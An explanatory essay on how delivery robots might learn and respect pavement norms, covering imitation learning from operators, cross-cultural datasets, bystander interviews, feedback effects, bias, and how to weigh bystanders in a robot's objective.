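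Obligations that applied only to certain roles were hardest to pass on. When the researchers replaced old agents with new ones, a prohibition on taking too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Role-specific obligations could disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each newcomer had so few agents in the same role to learn from. A robot would likewise see few examples of people making way for a guide dog, no matter how firmly people believe they should.

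When all the agents started as learners, they still converged on shared rules, but many of these served no purpose. Each agent tried out possible rules, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rules were real. A fleet of robots that learned partly from each other could invent pavement customs in the same way.

The main advantage of a rule over a weight is that people can read it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that without a language-like structure, norms would be hard to combine, apply to new cases, communicate or argue about. A shopkeeper who saw "do not use the north side of the street" on a robot's list could explain that people were avoiding that side only because of the roadworks, and an engineer could delete the rule. Neither could do much with a weight of 4.1 or a map of scores. Readability also makes false rules less harmful, if somebody checks the list.

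The newcomer can learn only the rules that its designers thought to list, and a street has far more possible rules than the 68 in the orchard. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could help by proposing rules in ordinary language and judging whether an action complies with them.

A robot also needs to know how far to go to obey a rule. In the simulations, the researchers assigned the newcomer a high penalty for breaking any rule it had accepted. The coffee robot would need a set penalty too, because a polite person would say "excuse me" and walk through if the detour were long enough or the kerb close enough to traffic.

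## Learning from demonstrations and moving to another city

In imitation learning, the robot copies someone who already drives it considerately, so an engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty for every rule. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the steering and the camera and laser readings. A model then learns to produce similar movements from similar readings, without anyone having to specify why the person steered around two people talking, for example.

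### How a robot copies its operator

He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, trained a model on recordings of people steering delivery robots. At each moment the model receives recent camera images, the robot's position and speed, and the next point on its route. It gives a probability to each of several possible paths, and training reduces

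loss = −ln(probability of the path the operator took).

If the operator went round a conversation and the model gave that path a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 90%, it is 0.11. Training adjusts the model until the average loss over all the recordings is as low as possible.

A model that predicts a single path instead of several can make a serious mistake. Suppose half the operators passed a group on the left and half on the right. The path closest on average to theirs runs through the middle of the group, which all of them avoided.

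Small mistakes also build up. A robot that heads two degrees off course is 35 centimetres out of place after ten metres, which is more than half the space beside it on a 1.8-metre pavement. Its camera then has a view that rarely occurs in the recordings, so its next prediction is likely to be worse. Recordings contain few examples of recovery because most show a competent operator driving straight along a clear pavement. He, Ma and colleagues therefore made artificial examples by shifting recorded paths sideways, generating what the camera would have seen, and pairing those images with a path back. Such design choices can matter as much as extra data. In *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a better model and training method cut collisions per metre to a sixth of what simple copying produced from the same recordings.

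### The operator as teacher

The robot learns bystanders' norms second-hand, without anyone asking them, from an operator who sees the street on a screen and usually works for the company. If the operator thinks pedestrians should make way for deliveries, the model will learn to drive as if they should.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, show how much a robot's training can depend on its human operator. They first trained a model called FlowPilot on 300 hours of recordings from 281 remotely steered robots in several cities. An operator then watched it drive and took over whenever its planned path looked unsafe or socially inappropriate. For each takeover, the researchers compared the model's planned path with the one the operator chose, and trained the model to prefer the operator's.

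On 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres, this extra training reduced the share of the distance that operators drove from 2.0% to 1.2%. The improvement is real, but operators supplied both the corrections and the test result, so it mainly shows that the robot's driving matched their judgment more often. If a pedestrian steps into the road early enough to make way, the operator has no reason to take over, and the model gets no training signal that the robot should have given her more room. The model could also be too cautious. In one narrow passage with pedestrians and other robots, it kept stopping until somebody intervened.

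### Demonstrations from five countries

ACME, the dataset by Marpally and colleagues, is the largest attempt so far to record considerate robot driving in different cultures. Eight teams in the United States, Singapore, Japan, Spain and Germany collected 29.35 hours of robot data from 3,013 short trips. They also collected 43.5 hours of overhead tracking, which recorded about 72,000 pedestrian paths that people checked and corrected by hand. The seven types of robot were two four-legged models, two shaped like suitcases, a small rover and two service robots.

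ACME's main predecessors were SCAND (2022), which contains nearly nine hours of people steering two robots by remote control, and MuSoHu (2023), which contains 19 hours recorded without a robot by people who walked around wearing sensors. Both consist largely of long, wandering trips, whereas each ACME trip has a destination.

The teams followed common guidelines. Operators had to:

- choose a destination before recording, and mark where each trip began and ended
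- stay as far from the robot as was safe, so that pedestrians would think it was driving itself
- use the robot's recorded phrases when it made sense to
- discard a trip if the robot malfunctioned or a pedestrian came over to talk to them.

The second guideline didn't apply to the suitcase robots, because a person walked beside them, holding the handle. The teams also looked for busy times and awkward places such as blind corners. They labelled 1,854 instances of a robot passing people in conversation and 328 of a robot crossing a queue.

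Under the guidelines, the operator decides what counts as considerate. The rule about discarding trips could also remove useful evidence, since a pedestrian who comes over to talk may want to complain.

Four of the teams recorded speech. In Singapore and Spain, operators could make the robot say "Excuse Me", "Attention, Robot Here" or "Please Give Way". They used "Excuse Me" and "Please Give Way" mostly in the same situations, when people blocked the robot or it had to pass close to them. "Attention, Robot Here" was for doorways, blind corners and people looking at their phones. A model trained on these recordings could learn when to speak, but "Please Give Way" is a request for bystanders to accommodate the robot, and the operator decides when that is fair.

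In Japan, the person holding the suitcase said "Excuse me" aloud, and much less often. Some of those apologies came after the operator had cut between people who were interacting, because they judged it the reasonable way through a dense crowd. A model that learned only the paths would copy the interruption without the apology. Pedestrians there were also responding mainly to the person and might be less forgiving of a suitcase on its own.

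Marpally and colleagues used ACME to test models trained on other data. ViNT and NoMaD, which predict where a robot should go, were trained partly on SCAND. MoFlow and AgentFormer, which predict where pedestrians will go, were trained on two older datasets, ETH and UCY. The table gives the average distance between the end of the predicted path and where the robot or pedestrian actually went. For pedestrians, this distance is based on the best of 20 predictions for the next 4.8 seconds.

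| Model | Error on the familiar collection | Error on ACME |
|---|---|---|
| ViNT (robot) | 0.46 m | 0.85 m |
| NoMaD (robot) | 0.79 m | 1.44 m |
| AgentFormer (pedestrians) | 0.47 m | 0.58 m, or 1.05 m for people on the move |
| MoFlow (pedestrians) | 0.41 m | 0.59 m, or 1.06 m for people on the move |

An error of a metre is more than half the width of the pavement in the coffee example, enough to put a pedestrian on the wrong side of it. The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of culture. ViNT and NoMaD did about as badly on MuSoHu, so much of the increase probably comes from unfamiliar recordings in general. The results also combine all five countries, so they cannot show whether a model trained in Germany does worse in Japan than in another German city. A robot can also get a large error without breaking a social norm, for example by passing a group on the left when the operator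 went right.

The overhead recordings give more evidence of local differences. They support what the researchers had taken as common knowledge about which side people pass on, strongly in the United States and Germany but only weakly in the narrow corridors in Singapore and Japan. Walking speed differed more between sites than between open areas and corridors at the same site, but people left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas.

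Even so, a single site doesn't represent a country well. Seven of the eight sites in ACME were university campuses, and the other was a science museum in Japan. Museum visitors slow down to look at the exhibits, so a robot that learned "Japanese" walking speed from ACME would partly be learning how people walk round a museum. The museum and the Singapore campus supplied almost three-quarters of the pedestrian paths, and the Spanish team had no overhead camera.

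### Norms from designers

SoGuDiff, the adjustable planner by Schaible and colleagues, also learns by imitation, but its example paths come from a cost function instead of an operator. Its norms therefore come from its designers and the research they relied on. Each example is labeled with the norm it illustrates, and the planner's four settings depend on those labels.

SoGuDiff is a diffusion model, which starts with a random path and removes the randomness in small steps. At each step, it works out a correction *C* for the scene alone and a correction *Cᵢ* for the scene with setting *i* switched on. It then applies

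*C* + Σ *wᵢ*(*Cᵢ* − *C*).

The weights *wᵢ* add up to 5 and are shared equally among the active settings. A single active setting has its effect multiplied by 5, but when all four are active, each is multiplied by only 1.25. The operator therefore can't strengthen every norm at once. On a scale from −1 (always passing on the left) to +1 (always passing on the right), the robot scored 0.76 when told only to pass on the right and 0.41 with all four settings at their maximum.

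The researchers varied the settings in 500 simulated encounters. Raising the distance setting from lowest to highest increased the average gap to the nearest person from 2.27 to 3.28 metres. Raising the group setting from lowest to highest cut the time the robot spent between people walking together from 20% to 7.5%, but the highest distance setting cut it to zero. The model has to infer who is walking together, and keeping away from everyone proved more reliable. An operator who relied on the labels to keep the robot out of groups would therefore have raised the less effective setting.

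This test was stricter than many because the simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot, so it could not get these results by making them step aside. But the trials on a real robot showed only that the styles looked different, not which style people on a particular street would want.

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a robot without recordings of real streets. The robot tries many actions in a simulator and receives a score for each. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) argues that hand-made scores reduce social behaviour to fixed criteria, but acknowledges that errors accumulate in imitation.

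In *RANGER*, Pang, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine the two. They started with 94 kilometres of driving in simulated buildings and streets, of which 60% came from a standard collision-avoidance program, 30% from a robot trained by reinforcement learning, and 10% from human operators. They then scored more than 800,000 candidate paths for four skills: avoiding collisions, yielding, joining a stream of pedestrians and passing groups. To score the last skill, they drew a circle around each group, added a margin of 0.65 metres, and took points off any path that entered that area.

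In 600 test runs in other simulated buildings, the second stage reduced the share of runs with a collision from 25% to 14.7% and raised the success rate from 57.5% to 63.3%. The robot still hit someone in about one run in seven, which is far from polite behaviour. Its closest approach to the centre of a group in conversation averaged 2.57 metres, compared with 1.99 metres for a rival method. It later completed a real-world patrol of about 110 metres without help.

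Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on hand-designed objectives "rather than autonomously discovering social norms from human behavior", and that their simulated pedestrians did not fully respond to the robot during training. The robot learned to satisfy a rule about circles. The rule may be a good one, but no bystander helped set the 0.65-metre figure it uses.

### Asking a model that has read about manners

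Designers can't write a score for every situation. A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture, may recognise situations that nobody listed. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of people posing for a photograph and a worker on a ladder.

Their robot first finds three to six paths that avoid collisions and draws them on its camera image. The vision-language model then picks the most appropriate path and gives a reason. GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, was too slow to use while driving, so the researchers had it make this choice for 4,851 images from SCAND and trained a smaller model to imitate its answers. In tests in four social situations, a four-legged robot using their system spent less time in people's personal space than the alternatives did and never entered the areas the researchers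 had marked as socially off limits.

This approach suits the window cleaner well, since most people who have written about ladders recommend keeping clear of them. It is less suited to local customs. Fang and colleagues describe the model as a proxy for "the average human", whose norms may differ from those of people on the street where the robot drives. The SCAND images show real pedestrians, but GPT-4o chose the path, so the norm ultimately comes from the text and images used to train it. A newer model might choose better without following local customs any more closely. The researchers measured interruptions partly to avoid relying on surveys, so they did not ask people whether they agreed with the choices.

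Once a robot has chosen a sensible path, it still has to act on that choice. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between reasoning about a social situation and moving appropriately in it. In the system by Fang and colleagues, people may have moved by the time the answer arrives, so the robot follows whichever of its current paths is closest to the chosen one.

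*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a café study in which hidden operators ran a service robot and decided whom to approach from small reactions, such as someone turning towards it or avoiding its gaze. The researchers then designed a system that picks out such moments and has a vision-language model interpret the video. The model's general knowledge still shapes the interpretation, but the person in front of the robot provides the evidence. A delivery robot could use the same approach to notice that someone had turned away or stopped talking as it came near.

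### Taking the robot to a new city

Suppose the coffee company wants to move its robots from a German city to a Japanese one. It should retrain only part of what they learned, and check whether more has changed than the side on which people pass each other. The table lists what the robots can keep and what the company needs to observe again.

| Behaviour | What to do in the new city | Until the evidence is in |
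|---|---|---|
| Detecting people and kerbs, braking, recovering from drift | Keep it, after testing on local pavements and in local light | Drive more slowly |
| Passing side | Film people meeting head-on, separately in wide and narrow places | Slow down early and let the other person choose |
| Passing distance | Measure it again, in quiet and crowded conditions | Leave as much room as the pavement allows |
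| Conversations and queues | Keep the assumption that people mind, but check how they stand and what they do when there is no way round | Do not drive through |
| People at work | Keep the general rule and learn the local signs, such as cones, uniforms and gestures | Wait for the worker or an operator |
| Spoken phrases | Have local people choose the wording and the occasions | Warn people at blind corners, but do not ask them to give way |

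The company should begin by filming without the robot, to see what people do for each other. Learning which side people pass on takes little film. If 70% of people keep to one side, about 50 independent head-on meetings will usually be enough to detect the preference. If only 60% do, it takes about 200. People following each other in a lane don't count as independent, so ten busy minutes of film may include only a few useful meetings.

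Next, local operators should drive the robot while the old model runs in the background without controlling it. Where the model would have taken a different path, the company can save the clip and ask people who use the street, including wheelchair users and people who work there, which path they prefer. Some disagreements will be harmless, such as going left round a bin instead of right. The others show which settings to change or which demonstrations to add. The operators should keep the trips in which someone came over to object.

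Retraining may not take much data. He, Liu and colleagues adapted FlowPilot to a four-legged robot with about two hours of recordings, part of which they kept for testing. The average error at the end of the predicted path fell from 2.99 to 0.91 metres. But they were adapting it to a different body, which affects every second of driving. Two hours on a pavement might include only one queue and no guide dogs, so rare encounters will need a longer search or staged demonstrations with volunteers.

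In the meantime, acting cautiously takes more than turning every setting to its maximum. When Schaible and colleagues raised SoGuDiff's distance setting halfway to its maximum, the robot ran out of time in 9% of encounters, compared with none when they lowered it by the same amount. A robot that freezes on a narrow pavement may keep its distance from everyone and still block a wheelchair user. The company should start on wide streets at quiet times, with an operator ready to take over, and mark places where the robot can pull in and wait. If a street has no such place, the robot should stay off it until the company knows how people there get past each other.

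## Telling a norm apart from people simply giving way

Even without a local norm of making way for robots, people step aside because they fear a collision, want a better look, or would do the same for anybody. Once the coffee robots are at work in their new city, their cameras will record people making way, and the company may take this for a norm. Pelikan and colleagues write that "accommodation does not imply acceptance". They think it suggests reciprocity instead, which leaves designers with the difficult job of building robots that give something back.

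*Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova's (2025) doctoral thesis on Starship's robots, describes one in Tallinn that came up behind two women waiting at a crossing and squeezed in between them. One of the women kept back, so the robot got her place at the front. A camera could record that she moved, but not whether she was being kind, felt nervous or thought the robot was rude.

### Why more video does not help

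Suppose the pedestrians on a street are either mostly willing to make way for robots or mostly resentful about it. Suppose also that they step aside 90% of the time in both cases, because nobody wants a 35-kilogram machine to hit them. By Bayes' theorem, each person who steps aside multiplies the odds that the pedestrians are mostly resentful by 0.9/0.9, and each person who doesn't multiplies them by 0.1/0.1. Both ratios equal 1, so after a million encounters the company knows no more about resentment than it did at the start.

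Now suppose the company asks ten people whether they mind, and eight object. If 10% of people would object on a willing street and 70% on a resentful one, each objection multiplies the odds of resentment by 7, and each answer without an objection divides them by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The result is

7⁸ ÷ 3² ≈ 640,000,

so ten short conversations favour resentment by about 640,000 to 1.

The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent and representative. If the eight objectors were friends who had just talked it over, their eight answers might count as only one. The ratio would then be 7 ÷ 9, which slightly favours willingness. The company should therefore approach people at fixed intervals rather than picking those who look friendly, and question them separately. It should also count those who refuse to answer.

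People who resent the robot may move differently from those who give way willingly. They might step aside later, or glare at it. But the company would have to ask some people how they felt before it could learn which movements signal resentment.

Video becomes more useful if the company changes the conditions and watches what happens.

| Possible reason for stepping aside | What the company could do | What would support it |
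|---|---|---|
| Fear of a collision | Slow the robot down much earlier | Fewer people step aside |
| Curiosity | Film again after several months | Fewer people stop to look |
| Ordinary politeness | Film pedestrians meeting each other | They make way for each other about as often |
| A belief that the robot has a claim to the space | Ask what people think of someone who refuses to move | They disapprove of the refusal |

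Ordinary politeness is also a norm, but it is mutual, so people who follow it would expect the robot to move over about half the time. But to find out whether people believe they ought to make way for robots in particular, the company has to ask them.

### What people say when somebody asks

Hardeman (2021), in *Encounters with a seemingly autonomous sidewalk delivery vehicle*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, reports 28 interviews with 46 pedestrians who had unexpectedly met such a vehicle on a footpath, whereas earlier research had asked people about imagined encounters. Hardly any of the pedestrians had felt physically or emotionally threatened, and they largely accepted the vehicle's presence, but they disagreed about how it should behave and who should have priority.

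So people can be content with a robot on the pavement without agreeing that they should get out of its way. Most of the complaints were about job losses and the general direction of technology, which recordings of footsteps would not reveal. There were more people than interviews, so some must have answered together, and their answers may not have been independent.

Dobrosovestnova interviewed passers-by in Tallinn and Cambridge and staff at businesses that load the robots. Their reasons for making way varied widely. One woman in Cambridge said that on a narrow pavement she would treat a robot exactly as she would a person. Some people in Tallinn kept their distance at first because they were afraid of breaking the robot or getting an electric shock. When one man saw a robot crossing the road, he first wanted to drive over it, because he objected to a private company cluttering up public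 space. If he braked anyway, he would have looked on video like a driver being considerate.

The interviews also contain some evidence of a real norm. The woman in Cambridge thought that people who refuse to move out of a robot's way need "a bit of a smack into reality". That comes close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, with a figurative sanction. But she did not think that robots should always have priority, since wheelchair users and others may find it hard to get out of the way.

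Several people also said they liked having some robots around but did not want too many. One compared them with e-scooters, which she thought could become a hazard as their numbers grew. So a recording of five robots on a street can't show what people would tolerate from fifty.

### Is helping a robot a form of consent?

Helping is better evidence of goodwill than stepping aside, because a helper could easily have walked on. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, a study from the University of Sydney, looked at why people help. The researchers drove a robot by remote control up to a puddle full of leaves and stopped it there, as if it could not tell whether it was safe to continue. The robot then flipped open a pair of lenses. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help.

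In 15.5 hours at three places on the campus, people helped the robot 29 times, alone or in groups. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people passed, or roughly 450 for every time somebody helped. Most passers-by did not notice the robot.

The researchers interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot. Fourteen had approached out of curiosity. After reading the message, some felt sorry for the robot, one worried that somebody's delivery would be late, and four thought they were helping to train the algorithm. Ten said they trusted the robot more afterwards, six said their trust had not changed much, and only one trusted it less.

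These answers show goodwill but not informed consent, because some of the goodwill rested on false beliefs. The robot's "on delivery" sign was staged, and hidden researchers were controlling the robot, so there was no driving algorithm to train.

The researchers also interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but left it alone. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it was in difficulty. Five of them thought it was somebody else's property and not theirs to interfere with, and one said it would be rude to touch it. Someone who walks past a stuck robot may therefore be following a norm, and the company shouldn't count them as indifferent or hostile.

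Some of Dobrosovestnova's interviewees helped because they were thinking of the customer waiting for the delivery. One wanted to set an example for her children, and thought that looking the other way might be impolite. These are good reasons to free a robot from the snow, but they have little to do with whether it should be there, so helping a robot doesn't mean agreeing to its presence.

People also disagree about what the help amounts to. In online comments about robots stuck in the Tallinn snow, one person called helping a moral duty, while another called it "crowd-sourced free labor". Dobrosovestnova argues that helping can be both care for others and unpaid work for a company, and that neither description covers it completely. That seems right, and it is another reason not to treat help as approval of the robots.

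If a company could count help as consent, it would also have a reason to build robots that look as though they need help. *What we Learn on the Streets* (Dobrosovestnova and Weiss, 2024) reports interviews with three Starship employees, who discussed passers-by helping the company's robots. The help surprised the company at first, and it later programmed the robots to ask for it. The employees said this was cheap to add and that people liked being spoken to. They also said the robots seldom need help, and that the company sends them the long way round to avoid crossings where somebody has to press a button. This suggests Starship was not depending on free labour, but a company with less reliable robots might.

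### People who are missing from the recordings

Everyone Dobrosovestnova interviewed had a positive attitude to the robots. She acknowledges this, and that she did not reach people from poorer backgrounds or the couriers whose work the robots might replace. Recordings include people who would never agree to an interview, but not people who have stopped using the street.

*Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) asked people who use mobility aids which pavement obstacles they could get past. Only 6% of motorised wheelchair users said they could pass a bicycle parked in the middle. This figure does not apply directly to robots, because a robot can usually move out of the way. A parked bicycle is more like a robot that has broken down or frozen.

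Suppose 20 wheelchair users take a street every week, and 12 switch to another route after robots block their way a few times. The cameras now record only the eight who can get past the robots. A model trained on these recordings would learn that wheelchair users get past robots without much trouble. If the robots behaved even worse and drove away all 20, the recordings would contain no difficult encounters with wheelchair users at all.

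A count of who used the street before the robots arrived would show that some people have since stopped using it, but not why. To find out why, the company has to reach people elsewhere, for example through disability organisations, care homes and local employers, and ask whether they have changed their route.

Starship's experience shows that this kind of contact can change a robot. Its employees told Dobrosovestnova and Weiss that disabled people had been "much more vocal as a group", and that the company had consulted them in most places where it operates. It was also working to make the robots better at detecting wheelchairs and pushchairs. But a company that listens to whoever is best organised will miss others, and Dobrosovestnova and Weiss suggest that human couriers may be among them. One employee said the company knows something about only one per cent of interactions, the formal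 ones with customers. Most of the people its work affects have no way to tell it whether they are satisfied.

### When the robot changes what it learns from

A robot also affects the behaviour of the people it records. Suppose that when two pedestrians meet, each moves over half the time, but when people meet a robot, they are wary and move over 70% of the time. A robot trained on these encounters learns to expect this, so it keeps going straight more often. People then have to move over even more to avoid a collision. The next recordings show 80%, and the robot learns this as a rule even though its own behaviour caused the increase.

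Researchers can isolate this effect in a simulator by making the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) compares robots trained among pedestrians who avoided them with robots trained among pedestrians who ignored them, each tested in both settings. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Training | Tested among people who avoid the robot | Tested among people who ignore it |
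|---|---|---|
| Among people who avoid the robot | 99.1% | 50.5% |
| Among people who ignore the robot | 99.9% | 96.9% |

Almost all the failures were collisions. The robot that had trained among people who gave way to it looked nearly perfect until they stopped giving way, and then it hit somebody in about half its runs.

People also lose time when a robot makes them move. In simulations for *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one robot had learned that people would avoid it, and they took longer to reach their destinations than it did. A company that looked only at the robot's delivery times would have considered the robot a success.

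One remedy is to keep the robot invisible during training. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) did this to stop the robot from learning to head straight for its goal and get too close to people. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls the technique "ghost mode" and has simulated people react to the robot only after training.

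A robot trained in ghost mode learns not to rely on people moving, but it doesn't learn when people would normally take turns. In the 2020 simulations, an invisible robot took long detours and had the highest travel time of those compared. The company can learn about turn-taking from its earlier film of the street without robots, and compare that with later film to see what the robots have changed. If people move over in half of their meetings with each other but in 80% of their meetings with robots, the company should treat the extra 30 percentage points as a burden the robots place on people, not as a local custom.

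This feedback can also make people less accommodating, as happened on roads in Tallinn. Estonian law requires drivers to give way to delivery robots at crossings, but the robots wait if they detect headlights. At first, drivers and robots often both waited. According to Starship's employees, drivers then found that there was no point in stopping. A model trained on recordings of these crossings would learn that drivers have no duty to give way to robots, even though the law requires it and drivers stopped doing it because the robots waited.

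### Norms that a robot should not copy

A norm can be unjust even if people follow it when no robot is nearby and defend it when asked. Terwilliger and colleagues cite research finding that race and gender affect how much personal space people get, including work by Dietrich and Sands on racial avoidance in the streets of New York. Terwilliger and colleagues' own evidence on whether pedestrians interrupt women more than men was mixed, but a robot could learn any such habit.

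Interviews can confirm that a norm exists, but not whether a robot should follow it. If most people on a street thought a certain group deserved less consideration, and expected each other to act accordingly, this would fully satisfy Bicchieri's definition of a norm.

*From Learning to Relearning* (2021) proposes that robots relearn at a later stage to reduce the biases they have learned from people. It also describes a model that estimates how much personal space each pedestrian needs, partly from gender, coded as 0 for male and 1 for female. Gender data is useful for checking whether a robot treats people unequally. But a robot that used gender on the street would have to guess it from people's appearance, and could then give them more or less room because of that guess.

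It is safer to keep information about gender and race out of the robot and use it only to check the results. Suppose people leave 90 centimetres beside members of one group and 110 beside members of another. The company should choose one distance for both, then measure whether the robot leaves that distance when volunteers from each group walk past. Removing gender and race from the inputs is not enough if the model still receives camera images, because it can pick up similar information from clothes or hair. A model that receives only positions and speeds gets much less of this information.

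Equal distances aren't always fair. Someone with a guide dog or an unsteady walk may need more room, and a robot that gave everyone 100 centimetres would treat them badly. The company can ask the people affected whether they want the extra distance. Somebody with a white cane may well want a robot to keep further away, but few people would want it to do so because of their race.

### The case for learning from behaviour anyway

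What people say can be misleading too. Most of Dobrosovestnova's interviewees had helped a robot or said they would, while in Sydney hardly anyone stopped. The comparison is rough, because the places differed and most people in Sydney did not notice the robot. Still, promising help in an interview is easier than taking the time to stop on the way to work.

Interview answers may also reflect how people see their city or themselves, rather than the robot. Several people in Tallinn were proud of the robots because they saw Estonia as a digital country, and interviewees in Cambridge thought the robots suited a university town. Someone who wants to seem modern may approve of robots in an interview and still be annoyed when one blocks the pavement. Her movements would then be better evidence than her answers of how much trouble the robot caused her.

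Attitudes also change with familiarity. People who were afraid to touch a robot relaxed after watching a few, and one woman thought that helping became more common after the media reported on it. If the company interviewed people only in the first week, it would mostly learn how they react to something new. Filming the street every month would cost much less than repeating the interviews, and would include people who always refuse to be interviewed. But the company can't tell from film whether people have come to like the robots or have given up objecting, so it still needs to repeat some of the interviews.

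Terwilliger and colleagues quote Robert Sommer, a pioneer of research on personal space, who recommended finding invisible boundaries by walking on until somebody complains. This can work for a person, who will hear the complaint and probably feel embarrassed. The method works badly for a robot if the people it inconveniences don't know whom to complain to.

The robot can copy a convention, such as which side to pass on, from film of what most people do. But film alone can't show who should give way, because that depends on what people owe each other. Until the company has asked people about this, the robot should give way at least as often as a pedestrian would, even if people keep stepping aside for it.

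## Putting bystanders into the objective of an agent that serves someone else

After a company asks bystanders what they expect of its robots, it has to decide how much weight to give those expectations relative to a customer's order. It builds this decision into the robot's objective, the quantity its software is designed to maximize.

### Weights, limits and deferral

A designer can add up everyone's gains and losses. If the user gains *G* and each bystander *i* loses *Lᵢ*, the robot picks the route with the highest

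score = *G* − *w* × (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + …).

The weight *w* sets how much bystanders matter. At 0 the robot ignores them, and at 1 a second of a stranger's time counts as much as a second of the customer's.

A designer can instead set a limit that no gain to the user can outweigh. The robot then picks

the route with the highest *G* that leaves at least 90 centimetres of pavement clear.

When it is unsure, the robot can also defer to a person, such as a remote operator, or to a fallback rule, such as waiting until the way is clear.

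These designs can disagree about the same trip. On the 1.8-metre pavement, a robot squeezing past the window cleaner's ladder leaves a gap of 65 centimetres, and the wheelchair needs 70. Suppose this route saves the customer 20 seconds compared with going round by another street. Five passers-by lose 3 seconds each while they wait their turn, and on one trip in 200 the robot blocks a wheelchair user for 60 seconds. The average loss per trip is

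5 × 3 + 60 ÷ 200 = 15.3 seconds.

With equal weights the score is 20 − 15.3 = 4.7, so the robot takes the route. The 90-centimetre limit forbids it.

It takes a large change to reverse the sum's result on behalf of the wheelchair user, but only a small one to reverse it on behalf of the passers-by.

| What changes | When the sum rejects the route |
|---|---|
| The weight on all bystanders | Above about 1.3 |
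| The weight on the wheelchair user alone | Above about 17 |
| How often the robot blocks a wheelchair user | More than one trip in 12 |
| The number of passers-by | Seven or more |

The sum has the advantage of counting everyone, including the passers-by, who bear 98% of the loss. The limit does not count them. It would let a robot delay fifty people as long as 90 centimetres stayed clear, and it would forbid the route even if the pavement were empty or the detour took ten minutes. The example also leaves out the pedestrians on the other street.

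One objection to the sum is that it lets one person's convenience justify blocking another, who gets nothing in return. Over 200 trips, the customers gain 4,000 seconds, the passers-by lose 3,000 and a wheelchair user loses 60. Her loss is a small part of the total, but a fleet making 100 such trips a day would block somebody every other day, and if only one wheelchair user lived nearby, it would usually be her. The 60 seconds also leave out the risk she might take to get past, such as going down the kerb into traffic. A limit protects her without anyone having to put a number on that risk, and she can check with a tape measure whether it is being met.

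A limit seems easier to justify for the wheelchair user, and a sum for the passers-by. A robot can use both by first discarding routes that break the limit and then scoring the rest, although this will make some customers wait longer for their coffee.

Deferring to an operator helps in cases nobody foresaw, but the robot has to ask in time. If the operator takes 15 seconds to answer and the robot is already beside the ladder, it blocks the pavement while it waits. The operator also works for the company, so the robot would be asking one side to settle a conflict between the company and a bystander. A fallback rule avoids both problems, though somebody has to choose the rule.

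### Reading preferences from the state of a place

A designer who wants to use weights still has to find out what bystanders would mind losing. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a room contains a vase that a person could easily have knocked over, she probably cared about keeping it intact.

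Their algorithm imagines a person, Alice, who has been acting in the room for some time. For each set of preferences she might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the things she could have done that would leave the room as the robot found it. It picks the preferences that make this state most likely, and combines them with the robot's orders:

objective = Alice's inferred preferences + *λ* × the order.

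*λ* is the weight given to the order. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

The same reasoning would apply to a strip of grass that offers a short cut between two pavements. People would soon wear a track across it unless they thought it wrong to cross, so unworn grass is evidence of a rule. But grass that leads nowhere would stay unworn with or without a rule, so the robot learns nothing from it.

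Shah and colleagues ran into this problem in their own tests. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided a vase in its path, kept off a toy train's track and picked apples without being told to. A rival method, which penalised any change to the surroundings, broke the train to stop it moving. But when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, their robot inferred that she didn't care about it and broke it. The robot avoided that vase when the algorithm allowed for Alice starting anywhere in the room, because some of her possible routes then passed it.

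The method needed a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for the list. It trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the present and used them to reproduce skills in simulated robots, sometimes from a single snapshot. For example, the system could work out how a running robot had come to balance on its front leg. It still needed a simulator. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a messy room doesn't show how clean its owner wants it, because he may have been too busy to tidy it.

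A street has the same limitation, since bins left across a pavement do not show that people want it blocked. Many people have also shaped the street, and its layout favours those with the most say over it, such as the council, shopkeepers and drivers. Many pavement norms, such as walking round two people talking outside a shop, leave no physical trace.

### Keeping other people's options open

Instead of inferring what people want from their surroundings, an agent can consider how well they will be able to pursue their own goals after it has finished. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add this to the agent's reward at the end of its task:

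total = *α*₁ × the agent's own reward + *α*₂ × the others' expected future reward.

They call *α*₁ and *α*₂ "caring coefficients". The others' expected reward is averaged over guesses about what they might want, so the agent doesn't need to know exactly who they are.

In one experiment, two simulated agents needed the same key to get into a workshop. They acted at the same time, so the first agent counted the second agent's reward as it went along. Every step carried a one-point penalty, and *α*₁ was 1.

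| *α*₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Waits while the second agent uses the key first | −33 | −25 |

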